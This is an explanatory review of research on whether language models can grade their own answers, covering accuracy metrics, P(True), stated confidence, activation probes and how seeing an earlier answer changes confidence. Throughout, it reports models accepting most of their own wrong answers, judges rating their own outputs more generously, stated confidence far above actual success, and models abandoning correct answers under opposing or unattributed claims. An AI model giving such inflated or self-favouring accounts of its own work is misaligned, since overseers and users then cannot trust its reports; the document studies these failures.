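# Can language models judge the correctness of their own answers?

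## What self-evaluation is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Self-evaluation is a model's judgement of whether an answer it produced is correct. Users request it when they ask a chatbot "are you sure?", and developers use it on a larger scale. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that review their own changes to a program, and assistants that decide whether an action they have just proposed is safe to carry out. How reliable these judgements are depends a good deal on which text the model has available when it makes them.

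### How a chat model reads a conversation

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The sequence is the model's context, and anything in it can affect the next token, including the user's question, the developer's instructions and the reply so far.

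A chat template fits a conversation into this format. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training chat models, describes chat templates in detail. The template turns a list of messages into one sequence and wraps each message, or turn, in special markers that carry a role label. The system label marks the developer's instructions, the user label marks what the person typed, and the assistant label marks the model's replies. Many templates also add markers for tool output. The sequence ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

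In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks a chatbot how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The chatbot answers six, and the user asks whether it is sure. The model's input now contains the question, the number six under an assistant label, and the challenge. The model continues this text as it would any other.

A model has no memory of giving an answer beyond the text of the answer. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude, so a developer can write a wrong answer, label it as the assistant's, and ask the model to check it.

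Researchers call graded text on-policy if the model generated it and off-policy if they took it from elsewhere and placed it in the transcript. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) instead keeps every word the same and changes only the role label. It tests several model families because each marks the same role with different tokens, so an effect that appears in all of them cannot come from one family's markers. Text in the middle of a reply is harder to manipulate. For example, Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject a request that ends in a half-written assistant message. Khullar and colleagues give no off-policy results for grading within a single reply, partly because of limits like this one.

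### Ways of asking for a grade

A user can ask the model to grade its answer in the same reply or in a later turn. Both are same-context grading, because the conversation that produced the answer is still in the model's context. In fresh-context grading, the same model gets the answer in a new session without that conversation. With either kind of grading, the prompt can leave out who wrote the answer (authorship hidden), or the researcher can remove the answer and have the model try the question again (answer hidden).

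| Way of asking | Is the original conversation visible? | Is the answer visible? | What points to the author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply | Yes | Yes | The answer is part of the reply in progress |
| Later turn | Yes | Yes | The answer has the assistant label |
| Fresh context | No | Yes | Whatever the prompt states |
| Authorship hidden | Usually no | Yes | Only the style of the text |
| Answer hidden | Yes or no | No | Nothing |

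Khullar and colleagues compare the first three arrangements. Their fresh-context version puts the text in a user turn, usually without a source, though some variants attribute it to another AI or to a human. They distinguish explicit attribution, where the prompt states who wrote the text, from implicit attribution, where only the text's position in the conversation implies the author. Explicit attribution is therefore possible even in a fresh session, for example if the prompt includes "you wrote this".

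Fresh context also comes in degrees. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers with different amounts of background. One had the full history of the session that produced a document, and another had that history plus its own first review. The other two worked in new sessions. One of them got the document and the original request, while the other got only the document and wasn't told who wrote it. Providing only the document suits a tutorial or a piece of code, but not a bare answer such as "six", which nobody can grade without the question. Song also points out that a new session differs from a person returning to a draft after a rest, because no time passes for the model and only the input changes.

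Researchers can hide a model's earlier answer from it without starting a new session. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The second prompt kept the question and the model's turn but replaced the answer with "xx", and the model then chose again.

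The word "blind" is ambiguous here because it can describe a grader that doesn't see the conversation, a grader that isn't told who wrote the answer, or a model that doesn't see the answer. Each design removes a different influence. A new session removes the reasoning and the user's hints that led to the answer. Leaving out the author's name removes only that label, and the style of the text may still reveal the author. Withholding the answer prevents it from swaying the model but leaves nothing to grade, so the model answers the question again and the researcher infers a verdict from whether the two answers agree. If the model makes the same mistake twice, it will appear to have confirmed a correct answer.

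### Measuring a grader

The simplest grade is yes or no, and two rates measure how accurate such grades are. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, (TPR + TNR) / 2, which is 50% for a grader that accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin.

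For *The Riddle of Reflection*, Abhinav P M, Saxena and colleagues (2025) collected 96 traditional riddles in each of seven Indian languages, like "what has roads but no cars, forests but no trees, and cities but no houses?" (a map). Five models tried to solve them under seven styles of prompt, giving 4,704 answers per model. Each model then got every riddle again with its own answer and had to judge whether the answer was correct by replying "Yes" or "No".

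Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most riddles, 39.09%. When it graded its own answers, it accepted all of the right ones, for a TPR of 100%, and rejected 4.34% of the wrong ones. At those rates, out of 100 answers, it accepts all 39 right ones and about 58 of the 61 wrong ones. Only 40% of the 97 accepted answers are right, so an accepted answer is about one percentage point more likely to be right than one picked at random from all 100.

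The perfect TPR is worth nothing here, because a program that printed "Yes" every time would achieve it too. Balanced accuracy, at 52.17%, shows the problem. The general formula, which Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, use to correct for lenient judges, is

share accepted = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR),

where g is the share of answers that are right. Dividing the first term, g × TPR, by the whole gives the share of accepted answers that are right. Mistral-Saba, another of the models in the riddle study, solved only 18.21% but rejected 43.57% of its wrong answers, with a TPR of 86.28%. Its "Yes" raises the chance of a right answer from 18% to about 25%. That is a more informative grade than Gemini's, even though an answer that Gemini has accepted is still more likely to be right.

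Abhinav P M and colleagues conclude that the better a model solves riddles, the worse it recognises its own mistakes. Five models are weak evidence for this, and one of them, LLaMA 4 Maverick, was poor at both, solving 15.09% of the riddles and rejecting just 10.40% of its errors. Weaker models may also make mistakes that are easier to spot. The scoring compared each answer with a single reference solution, so a model that gave a different but sensible answer and then defended it would be marked wrong both times. This probably makes the low TNRs somewhat too low, though a great many riddles would have to be misjudged to explain a TNR of 4.34%.

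When errors are rare, a low TNR is easy to miss. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the human experts more than 92% of the time. The judge with the highest TNR, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback and accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback. At those rates, it would agree with the experts about 82% of the time, roughly ten points below a judge that approved everything.

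A high TNR alone can mislead in the same way. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers found a larger share of the errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers.

A yes-or-no grade doesn't show how sure the model is. To measure that, researchers can ask the model to write down its confidence as a number, or they can read a probability directly from its computation. One such probability is P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when the prompt asks whether a stated answer is correct. Researchers often summarise these scores with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.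 For a grader that only says yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so Gemini's riddle grades have an AUROC of 0.52.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their size: among answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and weight each gap by the number of answers n in the bin:

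ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|.

Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not show whether a model is over- or underconfident. Kumaran and colleagues, who compare their models' confidence with an ideal reasoner's, use a signed version to show this. On the latitude questions, the open model Gemma 3 12B had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88 after they rescaled its probabilities to be less extreme.

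A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If Gemini had put 39% on every riddle answer, its ECE would have been almost zero, because its confidence would have nearly matched its average accuracy. Its AUROC would have been exactly 0.5, because identical scores can't help distinguish correct answers from errors.

### Why a model might accept its own wrong answer

None of these measures shows why a model grades its own wrong answer as correct. For example, one of Kumaran and colleagues' example questions asks whether Ban Pa Sak lies at latitude 16.8 or 25.3. If the true figure is 16.8, a model might pick 25.3 and then grade that answer as correct.

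The model may lack the knowledge to reject 25.3. If so, it should pick 25.3 about as often when its first answer is hidden, and bias isn't needed to explain the choice.

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to be more confident in an option because one has already chosen it. To test for it, researchers compare a model's confidence in its first answer, such as 25.3, when that answer is visible and when it is hidden, without adding new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues ran this test and found that showing the answer raised confidence.

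Confirmation bias is seeking or weighing evidence in a way that supports a belief already held, so it can appear only when there is evidence to seek or weigh. *DERELAB* (2026) treats it as giving contrary evidence less weight than logic requires. To test for this, a researcher can give the model advice of known reliability for and against the answer 25.3, then check whether supporting advice raises its confidence too much and opposing advice lowers it too little. Kumaran and colleagues also ran this test and did not find that pattern, so they report a choice-supportive bias but no confirmation bias.

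*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models seek evidence against their own guesses, using a task that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to 29 people in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2-4-6, and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples and being told whether they fit. The paper divides the number of proposals that don't fit the player's current guess by the number that do. This ratio averaged 1.79 for Wason's participants whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong. A low ratio is not always a sign of bias, as Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, a proposal that fits the guess can still refute it.

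*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confirmation bias" more loosely, for cases where a model judging another agent's work follows a false note from a supposed expert. Deference would be a better name, because the belief comes from outside the judge, which often reaches the opposite conclusion first.

Self-preference is rating one's own text above equally good text by others. To detect it, a researcher has to vary the author while keeping the quality the same. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) measures how often a model picks its own response over a competing one. Khullar and colleagues note that a high rate does not prove self-preference by itself, since a stronger model may pick its own answers because they are better. They use the term self-attribution bias for a narrower effect, in which a model rates the same text more favourably when the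 format implies that the model wrote it.

Leniency means accepting too many wrong answers, regardless of who wrote them. A lenient grader would accept 25.3 just as readily if another model had proposed it. *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge whether computer-using agents have finished their tasks, found a large group of judges that accept almost everything, including failures. A judge can also prefer its own answers without being lenient in general. On one benchmark in *CyclicJudge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harsher than the average judge towards every other model but 0.412 points more generous than average towards itself.

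The riddle study does not show which of these explains Gemini's 4.34%, because each model graded only its own answers, always with the answer in view. Gemini might have approved wrong solutions written by others just as often.

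## Where a model's judgement of its own answer comes from

Gemini had no answer key when it approved its own riddle answers. Without a key, a model can grade its answers usefully only if it has some other signal that separates good answers from bad ones. Researchers have looked for that signal in four places.

| Signal | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The question and the answer | The model gives each token of the answer a probability, and software combines them | How likely the model was to write this answer |
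| P(True) | The question, the answer and a true-or-false prompt | Software reads the probability that the next token is "true" | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Stated confidence | The question, the answer and a request for a rating | The model writes the rating as ordinary text | A percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain" |
| Internal activations | Numbers the model computes while processing the answer | A small classifier, which researchers have trained, weighs those numbers | A score for whatever the classifier learned to predict |

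### The probability of the answer's tokens

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, gives the two usual formulas. For an answer of L tokens, they are

sum = Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens),

average = sum / L.

Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they have more tokens. With or without averaging, the score measures how probable one particular wording is, and a true answer's probability can be split among many wordings.

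The score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five small open models and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. After the bare question, the average score was 0.149, and its AUROC for picking out correct answers was 0.568, not much better than guessing. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average was 0.732 and the AUROC 0.757. The score therefore loses much of its value for identifying correct answers when the same answer is scored after a different prompt.

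### P(True) and the claim that models know what they know

P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study by Anthropic. A model first answered a question. A second prompt then repeated the question, presented the answer as a "proposed answer", and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to option A. Phalod uses a version without lettered options, which counts only the balance between the two words:

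P(True) = e^T / (e^T + e^F),

where T and F are the model's raw scores for "true" and "false", combined over spellings such as "True" and "TRUE".

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and code. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and self-evaluation improved with model size in almost every case.

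The results in "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" support the "mostly" in its title. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives that its answer is correct, was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for typical answers. Twenty examples improved the calibration but did much less for the AUROC, which measures how well P(True) separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Models of every size were also better at grading answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model's own answers lie close to the border of what it would accept. Most of the tests used plain text predictors, not chat assistants. A version trained on human feedback gave badly calibrated probabilities on several tests until the researchers made them less extreme.

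The same paper introduced P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It is a forecast, made from the question alone, of whether the model will answer correctly. The researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it to make this forecast. After training on trivia only, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.606 on story completion. The training therefore carried over much better to some tasks than to others, and the forecasts were often badly calibrated on the new tasks.

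Later work suggests that how well P(True) works depends on the model and the questions. Phalod compared P(True) with the average token score in five small open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC of Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, it raised Qwen's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667, and TinyLlama's fell from 0.562 to 0.363. An AUROC below 0.5 means wrong answers tended to get higher scores than correct ones. The sum of the log probabilities, which needs no second prompt, was often the better signal on TruthfulQA.

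P(True) has one advantage in conversation. In the dialogues of *Not One Belief* (2026), it ranked correct answers well in both turns. It barely changed when the user asked again, and changed mainly when someone suggested a wrong alternative.

### Confidence in words and percentages

Many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities, so people ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage instead. The model writes "95%" by the same process as the rest of its reply, and the figure need not match any probability inside the model.

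Three studies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from the second half of 2026, show how much the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy varies by task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that when the model judged whether portraits were AI-generated, its average stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its balanced accuracy. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that the Ultra version forecast an average success rate of 61.7% on 100 open conjectures in geometry but achieved 10.3%.

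That last figure is a forecast rather than a grade of a finished answer. The model also chose the conjectures itself, keeping those it gave at least a 50% chance, and this kind of selection favours cases where the estimate is too high. But selection alone seems unlikely to produce a 51-point gap in a well-calibrated model.

Comparisons between models need some care too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, point out that if a model gives every answer the same confidence q and its accuracy a is lower, then

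ECE = q − a.

A model that always gave 98% confidence would have an ECE of 0.16 at 82% accuracy and 0.03 at 95%, although its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either case. When Yang and colleagues compared models only on questions where both were right or both were wrong, or reweighted the answers to equalise accuracy, the model that had seemed better calibrated was often worse calibrated.

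Stated confidence can still help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Confidence written alongside the answer had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, well above the AUROC for agreement between repeated samples. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. Rewording the request for a confidence rating moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

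Kim and Kang got a much less encouraging result by comparing different answers to the same question. On average, their models gave the correct reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their models were smaller, but the type of comparison probably matters too. A model can raise its AUROC over many questions by being less confident on hard ones, even if it would be equally unconfident about every answer to them. That doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

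The models also gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than other models' wrong answers, and about as much confidence as the correct ones. The prompt did not include who had written each answer, so Kim and Kang suggest that the models may have favoured answers they agreed with, whoever wrote them.

### A confidence signal stored just after the answer

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could already have formed an estimate while processing the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities by interfering with the model's internal computation. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind.

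Gemma passes every token through 62 layers. After each layer, every token position has an activation, which is a list of 5,376 numbers. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so an activation can't reflect text that comes after it. In the experiment, a line break came after the answer and before the request for a confidence rating. Any information about the answer's quality in the activation at the line break must therefore have been there before the request.

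The researchers found a direction in the activations that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers. Pushing the activation at the line break along this direction raised the model's stated confidence, and pushing it the other way lowered it. This effect peaked in layers 21 to 25. The same push at the token right after the line break had no effect. At the last token before the rating, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the signal moves from the line break to the place where the model writes its rating.

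Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested whether the line break stored only the content of the answer, such as the name of a city, by transplanting its activation from one question to another. An activation from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse transplant raised the rating of the low-confidence answer. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had no such directional effect.

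The researchers also blocked the last token before the rating from reading the question and answer directly. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token, so the model was not working out its confidence from scratch at that point. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, but only with a short prompt. With the original prompt, it had no effect, possibly because the signal could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Most ratings stayed the same even with the short prompt, so the line break is probably one of several routes, a possibility the paper allows for.

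Six measures based on token probabilities accounted for only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break accounted for 38%. Stated confidence was still no better than the average token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order system, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. A language model of this kind would report only how strongly its token probabilities favoured the answer. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the answer after it is chosen and can mark it as wrong, much as a person can recall a name and then realise it is the wrong one.

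The companion paper, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), argues that a first-order system can't detect its own errors, because it always chooses the answer it rates highest. This seems too strong for open questions. The best of many candidates may have a probability of only 20%, and a first-order system could reasonably report that that answer is probably wrong, though it couldn't prefer a different one. The case for a second-order system therefore depends on whether self-grades contain information that the token probabilities lack, which the paper tests directly.

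### From confidence to error detection

In the experiment, Gemma first answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable token, and rated its confidence in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A new prompt then showed it the question and the words "Your answer", followed by what it had written, a line break and an instruction to verify the answer with "Y" or "N". Gemma therefore graded its answer in a fresh context and was told that the answer was its own. In a final prompt, it saw its verdict and gave a second answer.

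Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at the first attempt. It then accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, about 82% of the answers it accepted were right, only slightly more than the 75.5% for all its answers. Rejections were rare but informative, since roughly 84% of the rejected answers were wrong.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues then tried to predict the verdict from earlier signals. Average token probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised it to 0.832. The difference was larger when they looked only at wrong answers and tried to predict which ones Gemma would reject. Token probability did no better than chance (0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737. This is the paper's best behavioural evidence for a second-order signal.

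The activation at the line break predicted the model's verdict even better. A linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, was trained to predict the verdict and had an AUROC of 0.986 over all answers, compared with 0.908 for a combination of token probability, stated confidence and whether the answer was actually right. Among wrong answers, the figures were 0.958 and 0.715. The model computed this activation before it read the instruction to verify, so most of the information needed to predict the verdict was present before the model was asked for one.

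A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also replaced the answer's tokens with averages. This nearly eliminated error detection, reducing its sensitivity, d′, from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means that the verdicts don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Restoring only the line break's original activation in layer 30 recovered about 74% of the loss. Restoring the activations at two later positions had no effect, although probes could read the verdict there too.

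Removing the line break's activation alone had no effect. Removing the activation of the answer's last token in layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.82, and removing both lowered it to 0.31. The model can therefore use the line break to detect errors but doesn't need it, apparently because the end of the answer holds much of the same information. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern.

The paper also claims that the activation shows which errors the model can fix. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma later changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for token probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict combined. The difference is statistically significant, but 0.614 is a weak signal.

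The probe scored much higher, between 0.81 and 0.86, when the researchers replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o. In most of those cases Gemma had answered correctly the first time, so a probe could score well by detecting whether Gemma knew the answer. Gemma accepted 59% of its own errors but, on the same questions, only 31% of the plausible planted errors and 2% of the unrelated ones. Its own errors were probably the ones it found most plausible, so this comparison can't show that it prefers its own answers.

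### Being right and judging oneself right

Most of these results concern the model's verdict on its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. The two usually agree, so a probe that seems to detect correct answers may instead detect answers that the model will accept. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separates the two by looking at cases where they disagree.

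Lu had four open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, answer each question eight times. The questions came from two areas, mathematics and the casts of films. Where a model had produced both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Only pairs with two clear verdicts, at least 70% for "yes" or for "no", stayed in the sample. This gives four groups:

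| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

If a model calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and then accepts the result, the answer belongs in group C. Lu took activations at the last token of each answer, before the request for a verdict, and averaged them within each group. Letting the letters stand for these averages, two directions follow:

judgement = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)],

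correctness = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)].

The judgement direction points from rejected to accepted answers, and the correctness direction points from wrong to right ones. Their sum is A − D, the difference between right answers that the model accepts (A) and wrong answers that it rejects (D). A probe trained on these two groups therefore mixes judgement with correctness.

A signal for correctness should score the rejected right answers in group B above the accepted wrong answers in group C, while a signal for the model's judgement should do the opposite. Lu fitted a direction for each on mathematics and tested it on films, then did the reverse. The judgement direction predicted the model's verdict in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction also tended to follow the model's judgement, even though it was fitted only on correctness labels. Its AUROCs for predicting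 correctness were between 0.167 and 0.441, which means it tended to rank accepted wrong answers above rejected right ones.

Lu kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only answers on which it gave a clear verdict, so these cases are not a sample of ordinary answers. Within that sample, verdicts were often wrong. In mathematics, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B accepted 93% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. Lu also tested only linear directions, so a more complex classifier, or one trained for a single subject, might still find a signal for correctness.

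The two studies mostly measured the same thing, although Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues describe a signal that detects errors and Lu describes one that follows belief. The AUROC of 0.986 is for predicting whether Gemma will write "Y" or "N", which Lu calls self-judgement. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of that verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues also found results that fit Lu's when they tested whether probes transfer between trivia questions and a second task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A probe trained on the second task to predict the model's verdict on its own answer had an AUROC of 0.934 on the trivia questions, but one trained on the trivia questions scored only 0.587 on the second task. Probes for whether a correction would succeed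 scored 0.477 and 0.547, close to guessing. In both studies, the probes transferred mainly the model's opinion of its answer from one task to another.

Researchers differ on what a model's opinion of its own answer consists of. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues describe it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Lu leaves open whether it reflects monitoring for errors or only commitment to the answer, and notes that familiar or fluent wording may contribute to it. The interventions in Gemma show that the model uses the signal when it grades itself, but not what the signal consists of. The correction result is the main evidence that activations contain information about correctness beyond the model's verdict, and it is weak (AUROC 0.614).

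A model's activations are therefore more useful for predicting its self-grade than for correcting it. Gemma graded 68% of its wrong answers as correct, and a probe trained on its grades would mostly reproduce that grade for those answers instead of flagging the errors.

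## How seeing its earlier answer changes a model's confidence

Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong trivia answers in experiments where the prompt always showed it the answer and described it as its own. Those experiments don't test whether seeing the answer made Gemma more confident in it. To test that, researchers need to compare the same model's confidence on the same question when its earlier answer is shown and when it is removed from the context. This comparison is hard to run with people because they remember what they said.

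### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues designed their 2025 study to make this comparison, using questions about city latitudes. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, and each trial had four steps.

1. Gemma gets a city and two possible latitudes and picks one. The researchers record the probability it gives to its choice, which serves as its confidence.
2. A second prompt repeats the question and either shows Gemma's first answer or replaces it with "xx".
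3. The same prompt passes on advice from another model and states how accurate that model is, from 50% (guessing) to 100%. The advice agrees with Gemma's first answer, disagrees with it or is neutral.
4. Gemma makes a final choice, and the researchers record its confidence again.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it was shown its first answer and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. Most of the changes followed opposing advice, after which it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. After neutral advice, it never changed a visible answer. The averages imply that it changed about 12% of the hidden ones, mostly those it initially had low confidence in.

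Seeing its earlier answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was hidden and the advice was neutral, Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. Showing the answer made the model overconfident, even though the answer contained no new information about latitudes.

Other models also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible. The drop was 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and 15.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o. After neutral advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible. Across all kinds of advice, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before it answers, changed 42.6% of its answers when they were hidden and 18.1% when they were visible.

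*DERELAB* tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, which kept its initial answer 43.3% of the time in conversations where new information changed the correct answer. Seeing that initial answer may not have been the cause, since the model could have failed to work out what the new information implied. Some reluctance to change is clearly useful, as GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant updates, compared with 36% for Llama 3.1 8B.

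The boost in confidence from seeing an earlier answer does not seem to grow as a conversation gets longer. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the prediction that confidence would rise over five turns in which a model built on its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 0.032, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. However, the samples were small, and confidence on factual and technical questions started at 98% to 100%, which left almost no room for it to rise.

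### Three other explanations

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested whether Gemma kept its visible answers by copying them without rereading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always gets right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was visible, so it was reading the question. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over all kinds of advice, so the test doesn't rule out some copying.

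Gemma changed its answer less often when its earlier answer was visible, even when the prompt contained all the information it needed. The researchers tested this by inventing 400 cities with four-letter names and listing their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma changed its answer 17.2% of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden. This suggests that the effect doesn't occur only because text in the context outweighs knowledge that the model has to retrieve from its training.

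In the third test, the second prompt described the first answer as the work of another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The earlier gap disappeared, and Gemma changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the experiment, an answer credited to Gemma swayed it strongly, but one credited to another model had no measurable effect. A careful reasoner would do nearly the reverse. Another model's answer is a second opinion, so if that model is any good, its agreement should raise Gemma's confidence at least a little. Gemma's own earlier answer adds nothing that Gemma couldn't work out again. The wording may have contributed to the result, because the prompt also told Gemma that it could change the other model's answer.

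### How much should advice count?

With two options and an adviser of known accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. After opposing advice, confidence in the first answer should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Either Gemma is right and the adviser is wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or Gemma is wrong and the adviser is right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Gemma's confidence should therefore fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and it should keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, Gemma's confidence should have risen to about 90% by the same calculation.

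When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the example, a drop of that size would leave Gemma with 37% confidence, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice moved its confidence only 1.10 times as far as the rule prescribes.

Gemma also switched answers more readily than Bayes' rule justifies. Under that rule, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. When the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 96%. The threshold was 92% at 60% accuracy and 77% at 50%, even though advice that is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than chance and should have no effect.

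The next table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

In the bottom right cell, Gemma looks fairly well calibrated, but only because two errors offset each other. Seeing its earlier answer raised its confidence, and it gave opposing advice 2.0 times as much weight as it should have, even after the researchers accounted for that boost. In GPT-4o the errors didn't cancel, and its confidence ended up 0.25 too low.

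Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found no confirmation bias, but they could properly test the weight given to supporting advice only when the answer was hidden. When the answer was visible and the advice agreed with it, confidence was already above 0.9 in most trials and had little room to rise. A model that can see its answer might still give supporting evidence too much weight, and this experiment would not have detected it.

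Training on human ratings may explain some of the sensitivity to disagreement, since it can reward models for deferring to people. But models also give in to claims that have no speaker. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared claims attributed to experts, to ordinary people and to nobody. When three claims supported the right answer and three opposed it, models abandoned right answers about 40% of the time, regardless of attribution. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tested models that work with images, three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer while its stated confidence stayed about the same.

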